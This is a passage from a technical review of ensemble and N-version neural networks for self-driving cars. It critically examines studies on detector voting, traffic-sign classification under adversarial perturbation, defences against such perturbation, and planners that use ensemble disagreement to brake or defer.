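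Tests in a simulator can have the same problem. In the stop-sign tests, the simulated car continued at 30 mph whatever the detectors output. By the study's formula, with a one-second reaction time, a car that had already slowed to 15 mph near the parked ambulance would need only about 10 metres to stop on a dry road, so detection at about 13.5 metres would have been early enough. The open-loop result is still a useful measure of the detectors, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a more cautious car would have missed the stop line.

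Scoring each image separately can also make unstable plans hard to detect. An ensemble that pools candidate paths may select a path to the left of an obstacle in one frame and to the right in the next. Each path could score well on its own, but a car that kept switching between them might drive straight at the obstacle.

Newer benchmarks reduce some of these limitations. Navtest, which *Mimir* uses, checks whether a planned path causes a collision or leaves the road, instead of only measuring its distance from a human's path. But other road users follow their recorded movements, so a cyclist will not brake when the car cuts in. Navhard adds a second stage with artificial images, in which the planner starts from a disturbed position. This tests whether the planner can recover, but it still does not have to drive continuously and deal with every consequence of its earlier decisions.

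## Tests of voting among different networks, and of deliberate attacks

Sun and colleagues' five predictors shared one design and often agreed on the same wrong path. Recent tests of N-version systems on road scenes and traffic signs offer some support for using different designs, but the gain over the best single network is small. Deliberate attacks are a harder test because an attacker looks for inputs that make the networks fail together.

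### Voting on object boxes

Before object detectors can vote, the software has to match their boxes. It groups boxes from all the members that have the same class and overlap enough. With an overlap threshold of 0.5 (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover), boxes of the same size and at the same height overlap enough if they are offset sideways by no more than a third of their width.

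The software then applies one of three voting rules, keeping a group if it contains boxes from any member, from at least half of the members, or from all of them. If only one of three detectors finds a pedestrian behind a parked van, the any-member rule keeps the box and the other two rules discard it. The any-member rule also keeps every false box, such as one around a shop-window reflection mistaken for a pedestrian.

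Weighted Boxes Fusion merges boxes instead of voting on them. It keeps all the boxes and averages the positions in each group, giving more weight to boxes with higher confidence. If one detector puts a car's left edge at pixel 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and another puts it at pixel 112 with a confidence of 0.3, the merged edge is at pixel 103. Merging can correct small errors in position, which matter when a car has to squeeze past a parked lorry. However, detectors may use the confidence scale differently, and an overconfident one will pull the merged box towards its errors.

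### Five detectors compared with five cameras

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared two ways of building an N-version detector in the CARLA simulator. The first ran five networks with different designs on the image from a single camera. The second ran one network, YOLOv8n, on images from five cameras spaced 30 cm apart across the car. Each camera recorded 2,000 images, and the simulator supplied the true bounding box for every object.

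The researchers scored the combined boxes by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision for one class of object is the share of output boxes that are correct, averaged over settings that range from finding few objects to finding as many as possible. The mAP is the mean of these values across classes, and a perfect detector scores 1.

They also proposed two measures that do not depend on a voting rule. For each image, they listed every real object and every false box. A member is right about a real object if it detects the object, and right about a false box if it does not output that box. One measure is the share of the list that at least one member gets right, and the other is the share that all members get right. Both are averages over images, so an image with one object counts as much as an image with twenty.

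| Set-up | At least one right | All right | mAP, any member | mAP, at least half | mAP, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 detector, 1 camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 detectors | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 detectors | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 detectors | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 detectors | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
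| 3 cameras | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| 5 cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |

With four detectors and the at-least-half rule, mAP was 0.609. This was only 0.021 higher than RetinaNet, the best of the four, which scored 0.588 alone. YOLOv8n, one of the weaker detectors, scored 0.522. With five detectors, all three rules did worse than RetinaNet alone.

The fifth detector, SSD, was the least accurate of the five, with an mAP of 0.427. Adding it also raised the number of votes required from two to three, because two is half of four but less than half of five. The results do not separate the effects of these two changes. The best score in the table came from requiring two votes out of four, one short of a true majority.

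The share of items that at least one detector gets right can be misleading, because false boxes can raise it. Suppose an image contains a van that both of two detectors find, a cyclist that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. At least one detector is right about two of the three objects, a share of 0.67. If one detector adds a false box, the list grows to four items, and the other detector is right about the fourth because it did not output that box. The share rises to 0.75, although neither detector has found another object. Part of the rise from 0.806 to 0.956 may therefore come from false boxes that only some of the detectors output.

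### Why extra cameras lowered the score

Nagao and Machida scored every camera's boxes against where the objects appeared in the central camera's image. A camera mounted to one side sees the same object in a different part of the image, so a good box from that camera can count as an error. On its own, the central camera scored 0.522. The cameras 30 cm to either side scored 0.394 and 0.385, and those at 60 cm scored 0.206 and 0.243.

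Geometry explains much of this, assuming that the cameras all faced straight ahead and the software did not correct for their positions. The object's shift in the image, as a fraction of its width there, equals the distance between the cameras divided by the object's real width. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a camera 30 cm to the side shifts the box by a sixth of its width, which leaves an overlap of 0.71. At 60 cm, the shift is a third and the overlap is 0.50, exactly the threshold. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the overlap is only 0.25 even at 30 cm.

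Displaced boxes also harm the vote because boxes for one pedestrian from five cameras can end up in five groups. The any-member rule then keeps several boxes for the same person, and the unanimous rule keeps none. A car with several cameras would need to convert the boxes to positions on the road before matching them. The experiment omitted that step, so it provides little evidence about how useful additional cameras could be with it.

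### Limits on what a vote can achieve

Nagao and Machida state that the reliability of the combined system lies between their two measures, whatever the voting rule. They reason that a vote cannot correct an error that every member makes or discard a detection that every member gets right, but neither limit always holds.

Suppose two detectors find the same car, but one draws its box too far left by 30% of the car's width and the other draws its box too far right by the same amount. Each box overlaps the true box by 0.54, measured as intersection over union, and counts as correct. The two boxes overlap each other by only 0.25, so the software puts them in separate groups and the unanimous rule discards both.

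Merging can exceed the upper limit because two wrong boxes can average to a correct one. Suppose both boxes are too far right by a quarter of the car's width, and one is too high by 15% of the car's height while the other is too low by the same amount. Each overlaps the true box by 0.47 and counts as an error. They overlap each other by 0.54, so the software merges them, and the average box overlaps the true one by 0.60, which counts as correct.

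The limits also do not apply to mAP, which is a different quantity. The share of items that all four detectors got right was 0.667, but the highest mAP that any rule achieved with them was 0.609. Across 35 combinations of three detectors, the share of items that at least one detector got right correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the any-member rule and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. This share can help developers narrow down a list of combinations, but they still need to test the combined output.

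### Voting on traffic signs

Some errors are more dangerous than others, and a vote can take this into account. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They weighted each vote using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by likelihood and harm.

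The researchers scored each possible misreading by severity. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit scored 10, less harmful errors scored 1, and mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign scored 0. To calculate a network's risk, they multiplied the frequency of each misreading by its score and added the results. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk. They used half of a set of 12,630 images of German signs to set the weights and the other half to test the system. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

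Some of the severity levels are questionable. For example, reading a stop sign as a general danger sign scores 0, although this mistake could make a car drive into a junction without stopping. Developers using the method would need to check these scores, because they determine both the weights and the system's safety rating.

A hard vote counts only each network's chosen class, while a soft vote averages the networks' probabilities. Either kind can use weights. The table compares the methods on clean images and on images that the researchers altered to cause errors, changing each pixel by up to 3% of its range. Serious errors are those that score 10.

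| System | Accuracy, clean | Serious errors, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Serious errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 33 | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 20 | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 16 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted hard vote | 98.2% | 16 | 60.7% | 62 |
| Soft vote | 98.3% | 15 | 61.9% | 66 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

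On clean images, the weighted soft vote correctly classified about 12 more of the roughly 6,300 signs than EfficientNetB0 did. Gao and colleagues compared the ensemble mainly with AlexNet, its weakest member, which makes the gain look larger. The majority vote was slightly less accurate than EfficientNetB0 because the two weaker networks could outvote it.

The majority vote also made 338 serious errors on the attacked images, compared with 66 for the soft vote, even though the two were almost equally accurate. When all three networks chose different classes, the majority-vote system used the output of AlexNet, the least reliable of the three. In such cases, a car could instead keep to the last speed limit it had read with confidence.

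The results for attacked images also need a correction. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so the weighted hard vote always matches its prediction. The vote and EfficientNetB0 have identical accuracy on clean images, but differ by five percentage points on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues must therefore have tested the ensemble on different altered images from those they used against EfficientNetB0 alone. They do not specify which network the ensemble's images were meant to fool. AlexNet's results are the same in both tests, which would be consistent with images made to fool AlexNet.

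If so, the test measured how well images made for one network fooled the other two, not how well an attack on the whole ensemble would work. The images often fooled the other networks. EfficientNetB0's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 60.7%, although its design is very different from AlexNet's.

A weaker attack, which altered each image in a single step, had little effect on the weighted soft vote, which remained 98.2% accurate. On ArTS, a second collection of signs, the stronger attack reduced the vote's accuracy only from 99.7% to 93.1%. An ensemble's resistance to attack therefore depends heavily on the attack and the data.

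### Why one attack can fool several networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example transfers when it also causes errors in networks other than the one it was made for.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why attacks transfer between networks by drawing on earlier research into what image classifiers learn. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the correct label in the training data but mean nothing to people. Networks use these patterns because they improve accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker can change such a pattern without visibly changing the object, and networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar patterns. An attack that fools one network may therefore fool another, even if the two have different starting weights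 or architectures.

An attacker who has copies of all the members does not need to rely on transfer and can search directly for a change to the image that moves the average of their outputs. Differences between the members can make this attack harder but do not prevent it. For small changes, each network has one direction of change that reduces its score for the correct class fastest. If all the members share that direction, the average is as easy to fool as a single member. If the directions of *K* equally sensitive members are at right angles to each other, the attacker needs a change roughly √*K* times as large, which is about 1.7 times for three members and 2.2 times for five.

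The voting rule also affects how many members an attacker must fool. Under a rule that brakes when any member detects an obstacle, the attacker must fool every member to hide a pedestrian but only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. A unanimous rule reverses these requirements. A majority vote among three requires the attacker to fool two members in either case.

### Attacks on combined defences

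*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences could make a strong one. The tests used small images of digits and everyday objects, and assumed the attacker knew exactly how each defence worked. The attacks defeated all three combinations.

One combination closely resembles a disagreement alarm. It runs a classifier on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. For every image they tried, He and colleagues found an altered version that caused an error without raising the alarm. On the photographs of objects, the outputs agreed more closely for the altered images than for the originals, with average disagreement scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively. An alarm that works well in fog may therefore miss an attack by someone who knows about the alarm.

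Another combination used a general classifier and a group of specialists, each trained on some of the classes. He and colleagues made all the relevant members agree on a randomly chosen wrong class. This took changes to the image 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but still very small. The last test used three separate tampering detectors, any one of which could flag an image. Evading all three required changes 60% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

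These attacks changed image files directly. A change to a real road sign has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, but a person with stickers or paint can make changes larger than 3% of a pixel's range. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, adversarial examples still worked after being photographed. In the simulated stop-sign tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the five detectors' outputs also became more similar as the detectors missed an altered sign.

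### Training members to differ

If attacks transfer because members are similar, training them to differ might help. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks together and rewarded them for spreading the probability left over from the correct class across different wrong classes. Given a stop sign, two members would both give the highest probability to "stop", but one might give most of the rest to "no entry" and the other to "give way". A change that pushes one member towards "no entry" should then have less effect on the other.

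On a standard collection of small photographs, an attack reduced accuracy to 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble and 48.4% for the specially trained one. The special training also lowered the ensemble's error rate on clean images from 6.8% to 6.6%, even though the individual members became less accurate. Pang and colleagues also found that disagreement over the wrong classes could reveal many attacked images. Unlike He and colleagues, they did not design their attacks to evade such a check.

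Tramèr and colleagues (2020) doubted these results in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Pang and colleagues had stopped several of their attacks after only ten steps, probably too soon to find the most damaging changes. Their ensemble had also done better than a leading network trained on attacked images, which Tramèr and colleagues thought unlikely. Tramèr and colleagues tested the released networks with stronger attacks and concluded that the ensemble was not robust. In 2025, Gao and colleagues also used ten steps for their stronger attack on traffic signs, so their figures may overstate how well the ensemble would resist a determined attacker.

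Tramèr and colleagues found a larger problem in another ensemble. Its designers gave each member a different yes-or-no task, such as separating one random half of the classes from the other, and combined the answers to identify the class. They reported 57% accuracy under attack, but this apparent strength came from the numerically unstable way the software combined the outputs, which kept standard attacks from finding input changes that would cause errors. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and strengthened the attack, accuracy fell below 5%, showing that the members were still vulnerable.

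Later methods try more directly to give the members different weaknesses. In DVERGE, Yang and colleagues repeatedly create images that exploit the patterns one member has learned, then train the other members to classify those images correctly. They report that attacks made for one member almost stopped working on the others, and that adding members made the ensemble more resistant to attacks made for outside networks. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. These claims concern attacks made for one network and used on another. To resist an attacker with full access to the ensemble, they propose combining DVERGE with adversarial training, which trains networks on attacks against themselves and usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

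Other researchers have measured how far the members' most damaging directions of change differ. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a correlation between a measure of this kind and an ensemble's resistance to attack. *TRS* (2021) presents a training method that encourages these directions to differ and makes the members' outputs change more smoothly. Smoothness matters because the directions might differ at the original image but line up a short distance away. The method applies its penalty to every pair of members, so five members make ten pairs, and training takes more computation as the ensemble grows.

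### Different architectures or different random seeds

The clearest evidence on different architectures comes from Nagao and Machida's tests of pairs of detectors. The rate at which both detectors err plus the rate at which at least one errs equals the sum of their separate error rates. These two published measures can therefore be used to calculate how often a pair's errors would coincide if they were independent.

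YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one design, were wrong on an average of 18.8% of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most 3.6% of items, but both were wrong on 14.5%, four times as many. FCOS and SSD, which have quite different designs, had a slightly higher average error rate of 19.6%. Both were wrong on 7.1% of items, less than twice the 3.9% expected from independent errors. False boxes affect these figures, but the difference between the pairs is large.

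The same pattern appeared with three detectors. Adding YOLOv5n to the two other YOLO networks raised the share of items that at least one network got right only from 0.855 to 0.869. Adding FCOS instead raised it to 0.932.

Combining detectors that shared fewer errors did not guarantee better output. The combination of RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD had the highest share of items that at least one member got right, at 0.947. Under the at-least-half rule, its mAP was 0.557, compared with 0.570 for FCOS alone. None of the 35 three-detector combinations beat RetinaNet's 0.588 under that rule, and the best combination under the any-member rule scored 0.593.

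Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that is rarely right on the same items as the first two. This can favour an inaccurate detector, because a network that is often wrong will rarely be right on the same items as the others. Developers should therefore set a minimum accuracy before they compare how much the errors overlap.

An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds avoids that problem, because its members are about equally accurate. Diet and colleagues' five copies of one classifier beat a single copy in every weather condition they tested. But copies of one network probably share even more errors than two versions of YOLO do. Neither Nagao and Machida nor Gao and colleagues included a seed-only ensemble, so their results do not show how much different architectures would improve on one. A fair test could compare three copies of RetinaNet with three different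 detectors of similar accuracy, using the same computing budget for both groups.

Different architectures are worth trying as a way to reduce ordinary errors when several of them are nearly as good as the best. They are a poor defence against deliberate attacks if all the networks learned from the same images. A developer who wants to claim such protection needs to test the complete system with an attack designed to defeat both its voting rule and its disagreement alarm.

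## Driving in simulation with an ensemble making decisions

In a closed-loop test, the system drives the car and each action changes what it meets next, so small errors can build up in a way that they can't on recorded data. A heading that is off by one degree moves the car about 17 centimetres sideways for every 10 metres it travels. Rare errors also add up over a journey, so a car that handles each junction safely 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting safely through a hundred.

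Closed-loop tests also show how much caution limits a car's progress. A car can avoid collisions by not moving, so researchers report collisions alongside a measure of progress, such as the share of trips that reach their destination or the time they take. An ensemble that stops the car whenever its members disagree may have few collisions but make too little progress to be useful.

### Scoring a plan with several networks

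*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning, which Malinin and colleagues later adapted for their forecasting baselines. Each network in the ensemble learns from recordings of an expert driver and can then score any proposed plan by how likely the expert would have been to drive it.

The member scores the plan one position at a time. Given the scene and the positions so far, it outputs a normal distribution for the next position. The score is the sum of the log probability densities that these distributions give to the plan's positions. The planner then adds a term that favours plans ending near the navigation system's next goal.

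The planner takes the mean or minimum of the members' scores for each plan and follows the plan with the best combined score. Filos and colleagues also tested the maximum for comparison. The table uses invented scores to show how the three rules can lead to different choices at a roundabout. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
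|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the central island | −1 | −10 | −10 | −7 | −10 | **−1** |
| Tight line close to the island | −2 | −2 | −5 | **−3** | −5 | −2 |
| Wide line around the island | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | **−4** | −4 |

Under the maximum rule, one badly mistaken member is enough to send the car over the island. The mean rule selects the tight line, which two members score highly, and the minimum rule selects the wide line, which no member scores very badly. All three rules combine scores instead of paths, so the car always follows one complete plan.

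The planner searches for the best plan by repeatedly adjusting the positions in whichever direction raises the combined score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a library of 64 typical plans taken from the training data. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. Better scoring cannot help if no plan in the library suits the road. For example, a library from a town without roundabouts may contain no plan that goes around one.

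### Success on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. The planners learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town and then drove on kinds of road missing from their training, including roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. Each scene ran ten times with different starting conditions. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a breach of the traffic rules. The table gives success rates for a planner with one network and for the three ways of combining an ensemble's scores.

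| Scenes | Runs | One network | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74.3% ± 11.3 | 68.6% ± 9.0 | 84.3% ± 14.2 | 87.1% ± 14.2 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1% ± 14.5 | 50.9% ± 20.6 | 64.5% ± 23.3 | 62.7% ± 5.2 |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0% ± 10.5 | 75.0% ± 0.0 | 97.5% ± 7.9 | 87.5% ± 13.2 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0% ± 9.4 | 6.0% ± 9.7 | 38.0% ± 6.3 | 42.0% ± 6.3 |

The mean and the minimum both beat the single network on every kind of road, but neither was consistently better than the other. The maximum did worst at roundabouts, where it succeeded in only 6% of runs. This weakness did not show up in an open-loop test on recordings from Boston, where the maximum rule's average position error was 3.53 metres, slightly lower than the single network's 3.64.

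The margins that Filos and colleagues label as standard errors match standard deviations across the ten repeats. On the hills, for example, nine perfect repeats and one in which the car failed one of the four scenes would give a mean of 97.5% and a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The standard error of the mean would then be 7.9/√10, or about 2.5 points. Many of the differences would look doubtful if the margins were standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the mean rule's 18-point advantage over the single network at roundabouts has a standard error of about 3.6 points and is unlikely to be chance. Its 10-point advantage on abnormal turns has a standard error of about 5.7 points and is less certain.

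The tests used only five roundabout scenes and four hill scenes, and repeating a scene ten times provides little evidence about how the planner would handle a different one. Even the best rule failed in 58% of the roundabout runs.

Infractions per kilometre changed less consistently. The mean rule reduced them from 6.87 to 0.26 on hills, but on abnormal turns they rose from 5.56 to 7.86 even though more runs succeeded. Perhaps fewer runs went wrong but each bad run contained more infractions. The margins of 4.06 and 5.70 are so wide that the increase could also be due to chance.

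Another result suggests that better sensors would not have solved the problem. Filos and colleagues tested a planner that received the simulator's exact description of the scene instead of sensor data. It succeeded in 65% of runs in the busy town, about as often as the ensemble, but in none of the roundabout runs. It was trained differently from the ensemble, which complicates the comparison, but exact knowledge of the scene did not make up for an unfamiliar road layout.

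### Asking for help before a crash

Robust imitative planning treats high variance among the members' scores as a warning. In the invented example, the variance is 18 for the plan over the island, 2 for the tight line and 0 for the wide line. The planner checks only the plan it has selected, so it can follow the wide line without an alarm despite the members' strong disagreement about another plan. This is sensible as long as the selected plan is safe, but the planner would also raise no alarm if the members all made the same mistake about that plan.

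To test the warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that the ensemble's variance was a useful sign of an approaching crash, while the single network's own score was not. At 10 m/s, a car travels 40 metres in four seconds, which is ample distance to stop. They show the result in a chart without giving detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often the warning would interrupt safe driving.

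An adaptive version of the planner asks an expert for a plan when the variance exceeds a threshold. The car drives the expert's plan, and the members then train on it. On the most difficult CARNOVEL tasks, success rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which can reply immediately. A human passenger would first have to notice the request and understand the scene, which might take much of the four seconds. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that a network can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, but they did not try to solve this problem.

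### Adding random functions to increase disagreement

Other researchers have used ensembles with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble of ten networks to drive a 16-metre lorry on a simulated three-lane motorway. Every second, the software chose one of ten actions. Nine combined a small change in speed, or none, with staying in lane or moving left or right. The tenth was hard braking at 4 m/s². Each network estimated the total future reward for every action, giving less weight to later rewards.

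Separately trained networks can agree in situations that none of them has met, as the predictors in Sun and colleagues' experiments often did. Hoel and colleagues countered this by adding a randomized prior to each member. If Qₖ is member k's estimate of the value of action a in situation s, then

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Here fₖ is an ordinary network that learns from experience, while pₖ is a second network whose weights keep their random starting values. The constant β sets how much pₖ contributes to the sum. In familiar situations, training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the rewards, which cancels pₖ and makes the members agree. In an unfamiliar situation, fₖ has not learned to cancel pₖ, so the members' estimates spread out. Each member also trained on its own random selection of about half of the experiences.

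Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In ordinary traffic, this ratio settled around 0.01 for the chosen action, so they set a threshold of 0.02. The software ruled out every action above the threshold and chose the remaining action with the highest average value. If no action remained, the lorry stayed in its lane and braked hard.

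In traffic like that used for training, both the ensemble and a single network soon learned to avoid collisions, although the single network still crashed occasionally later in training. The ensemble earned slightly more reward and performed more steadily.

Hoel and colleagues then tested the lorry in situations absent from its training. In one, a vehicle had stopped in the lorry's lane and slower traffic prevented a lane change. The lorry was travelling at 25 m/s with a sensor range of 200 metres. Stopping gently at 1 m/s² would have taken about 310 metres, but hard braking needed only 78. The single network braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ensemble's average would also have led to a crash, since it gave the highest value to keeping the same speed. But the disagreement between the networks exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within range, which made the lorry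 brake hard in time to avoid a crash.

In the other situation, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane that the lorry wanted to enter. The single network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's disagreement was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for staying in lane and slowing gently. Only the second value was below the threshold of 0.02, so the lorry waited until the car had passed. These margins were small, whereas oncoming vehicles, which differ much more from one-way traffic, raised disagreement above 0.2. These examples show how the method can work, but they do not give a collision rate.

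Training the ensemble took 72 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 36 for the single network. The time only doubled because the computer could update the ten members in parallel.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty at a junction

High disagreement in these tests meant that the lorry was in unfamiliar conditions. A familiar manoeuvre can also be dangerous, for example when a wall hides the crossing traffic. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, extended the method to measure both kinds of uncertainty. Each of ten members predicts a distribution of future rewards for every action. The software averages these distributions quantile by quantile and uses the variance of the result to measure aleatoric uncertainty. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the members' mean rewards vary.

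If both variances are below their thresholds, the car takes the action with the highest average reward. Otherwise, it stops before the junction if it still can. If it is too late to stop there, it takes the highest-reward action anyway, because stopping then could leave it in the path of crossing traffic.

Hoel and colleagues tested the method on a 12-metre lorry crossing a junction with dense traffic and a partly blocked view. They trained each system five times and ran each trained version through the same 1,000 crossings. The other cars did not brake or otherwise react to the lorry. This made collisions more frequent and differences between the systems easier to measure, so the collision rates are useful only for comparing the systems.

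| System | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| One network, mean reward only | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ten members, mean reward only | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| One network, reward distribution | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ten members, reward distributions | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| The same, with an aleatoric threshold | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| The same, with a stricter aleatoric threshold | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| The same, with the looser aleatoric threshold and an epistemic one | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

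A single network that predicted a distribution reduced collisions almost as much as an ensemble of ten networks that predicted only the mean, and it took a third of the time to train. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone.

The last three rows are the best evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. With the looser aleatoric threshold, the lorry still collided in 0.3% of crossings. A stricter threshold eliminated these collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Keeping the looser threshold and adding an epistemic one also eliminated them, and lengthened the average crossing by less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were rare in training, so the ensemble members still disagreed about them.

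Zero collisions in 5,000 crossings does not show that the system is safe enough for the road. Even if all the crossings had been independent, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

Hoel and colleagues also raised the top speed of the crossing cars from the 15 m/s used in training to as much as 25 m/s. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions increased sharply. A strict threshold kept them close to zero, but more trips ran out of time because the lorry kept waiting. Waiting may be the right response to traffic the system has not learned to handle, but on a real road a queue would form behind the lorry.

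The number of members mattered more for this warning than for ordinary driving. In familiar traffic, ensembles of 3, 10 and 30 members that predicted only the mean had collision rates of 3.0%, 1.5% and 1.9%. In fast traffic, an ensemble needed enough members and a large enough β for its disagreement to reveal the danger. A developer who chose the number of members by performance in familiar traffic could therefore end up with a weak warning. Training took 12 hours for the simplest network and 96 hours for an ensemble of ten members that predicted distributions.

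In a separate test with sparse traffic and a blocked view, the reward caused most of the danger. A single network that maximised its average reward drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of crossings. Its predicted distribution of outcomes included a possible collision, but crossing fast still had the best average reward. When Hoel and colleagues trained the network to maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes instead, collisions fell to 0.1% and the average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. Adding more networks to form an ensemble would not have corrected the original choice, because they would all have learned from the same reward that the risk was worth taking.

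### Voting on whether to replace a simpler planner

A system can also use an ensemble to choose between two complete planners. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does this for a left turn across traffic at a T-junction without signals, simulated in CARLA. The baseline is a conventional planner that generates several paths, predicts the movement of other vehicles with a simple model, and selects the best-scoring path that appears free of collisions. If there is none, it brakes.

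Ten networks estimate the value of the baseline's action and of each alternative. Each network votes for any alternative that it values more highly than the baseline's action, and the alternative with the most votes becomes the candidate. The car uses the candidate only if its average value is at least as high as the baseline's and its share of the votes exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, for example, at least eight of the ten networks would have to vote for it. The system must also have trained on both actions often enough in similar situations. If any condition fails, the car follows the baseline.

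Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts at the turn for each stage of training. An ordinary reinforcement-learning system did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps. The combined system did better than the baseline throughout, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% as training continued. Raising the voting threshold made the car use the baseline more often and brought its performance closer to the baseline's. Collisions and five-second standstills both counted as failures, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 5.2% were crashes.

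Zhou and colleagues say their method guarantees at least the baseline's performance. The results are consistent with that, but the guarantee depends on the networks' estimated values. If most of the networks overestimate the value of the same narrow gap in traffic, a dangerous turn will pass the vote. The training-count rule provides some protection because it does not depend on disagreement between the networks. In one situation absent from the training data, the variance between the networks was 0.017, close to the 0.013 in a situation they had trained on 38 times, but the training counts of zero and 38 are easy to tell apart.

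This arrangement differs from a vote among similar planners because the baseline works differently and does not learn from the same data. The baseline must still be good enough to take over. At this junction, the system that relied mostly on the baseline early in training failed in about a third of attempts.

### Keeping a longer gap when members disagree

The cruise control that Li and colleagues developed in 2024 keeps a longer gap when its six networks disagree, and has no separate alarm or fallback. The networks take a pair of camera images as input. They were trained on 20,706 pairs from CARLA, all showing the same model of car at midday in clear weather.

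Twice a second, the controller plans the car's acceleration for the next three seconds. It balances several aims, such as smooth driving and staying close to the set speed, while trying to keep a gap of at least 15 metres. Li and colleagues required an 80% probability that the gap would be long enough one second ahead, 60% two seconds ahead and 40% three seconds ahead. These requirements are much looser than the 95% in the earlier headway example.

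Oddly, the limit for three seconds ahead allows a shorter expected gap when uncertainty is greater. With a normal distribution, the 80% probability required at one second adds a margin of 0.84 standard deviations to the 15 metres, and the 60% required at two seconds adds 0.25, but the 40% required at three seconds subtracts 0.25. Uncertainty also grows with the time ahead. By the study's formulas, if the current and previous estimates each have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the margins are about +2.9 metres after one second, +1.3 after two and −2.1 after three. Only the two nearer limits therefore require extra distance for uncertainty. When no plan satisfies all the limits, the controller can break any of them at a penalty.

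Li and colleagues tested the controller in 56 simulated runs in which the car in front followed speeds recorded from real vehicles on German motorways. Each run began with a gap of 5 metres and the following car travelling 5 m/s faster, which left one second before impact. The controller restored a safe gap within four seconds. However, the required gap does not change with speed, and at 20 m/s a car covers a 15-metre gap in 0.75 seconds.

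The members' estimates differed most when the car in front was more than 20 metres away and appeared as a dark speck in the low-resolution images. More training examples of the same kind might not reduce this disagreement, because the images contain too little detail. The controller does not need to distinguish uncertainty caused by limited training data from uncertainty caused by poor images, since a longer gap is a reasonable response to both.

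To test conditions outside the training data, Li and colleagues replaced the black saloon car with a red fire engine and the clear midday weather with heavy rain at sunset. The variance increased and the car slowed below its set speed. This single example had no comparison controller, so it does not show how much the ensemble contributed. A useful test would compare the ensemble with one network and a fixed, longer gap, and would include scenes in which all six networks overestimate the distance.

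### Many plans from one network

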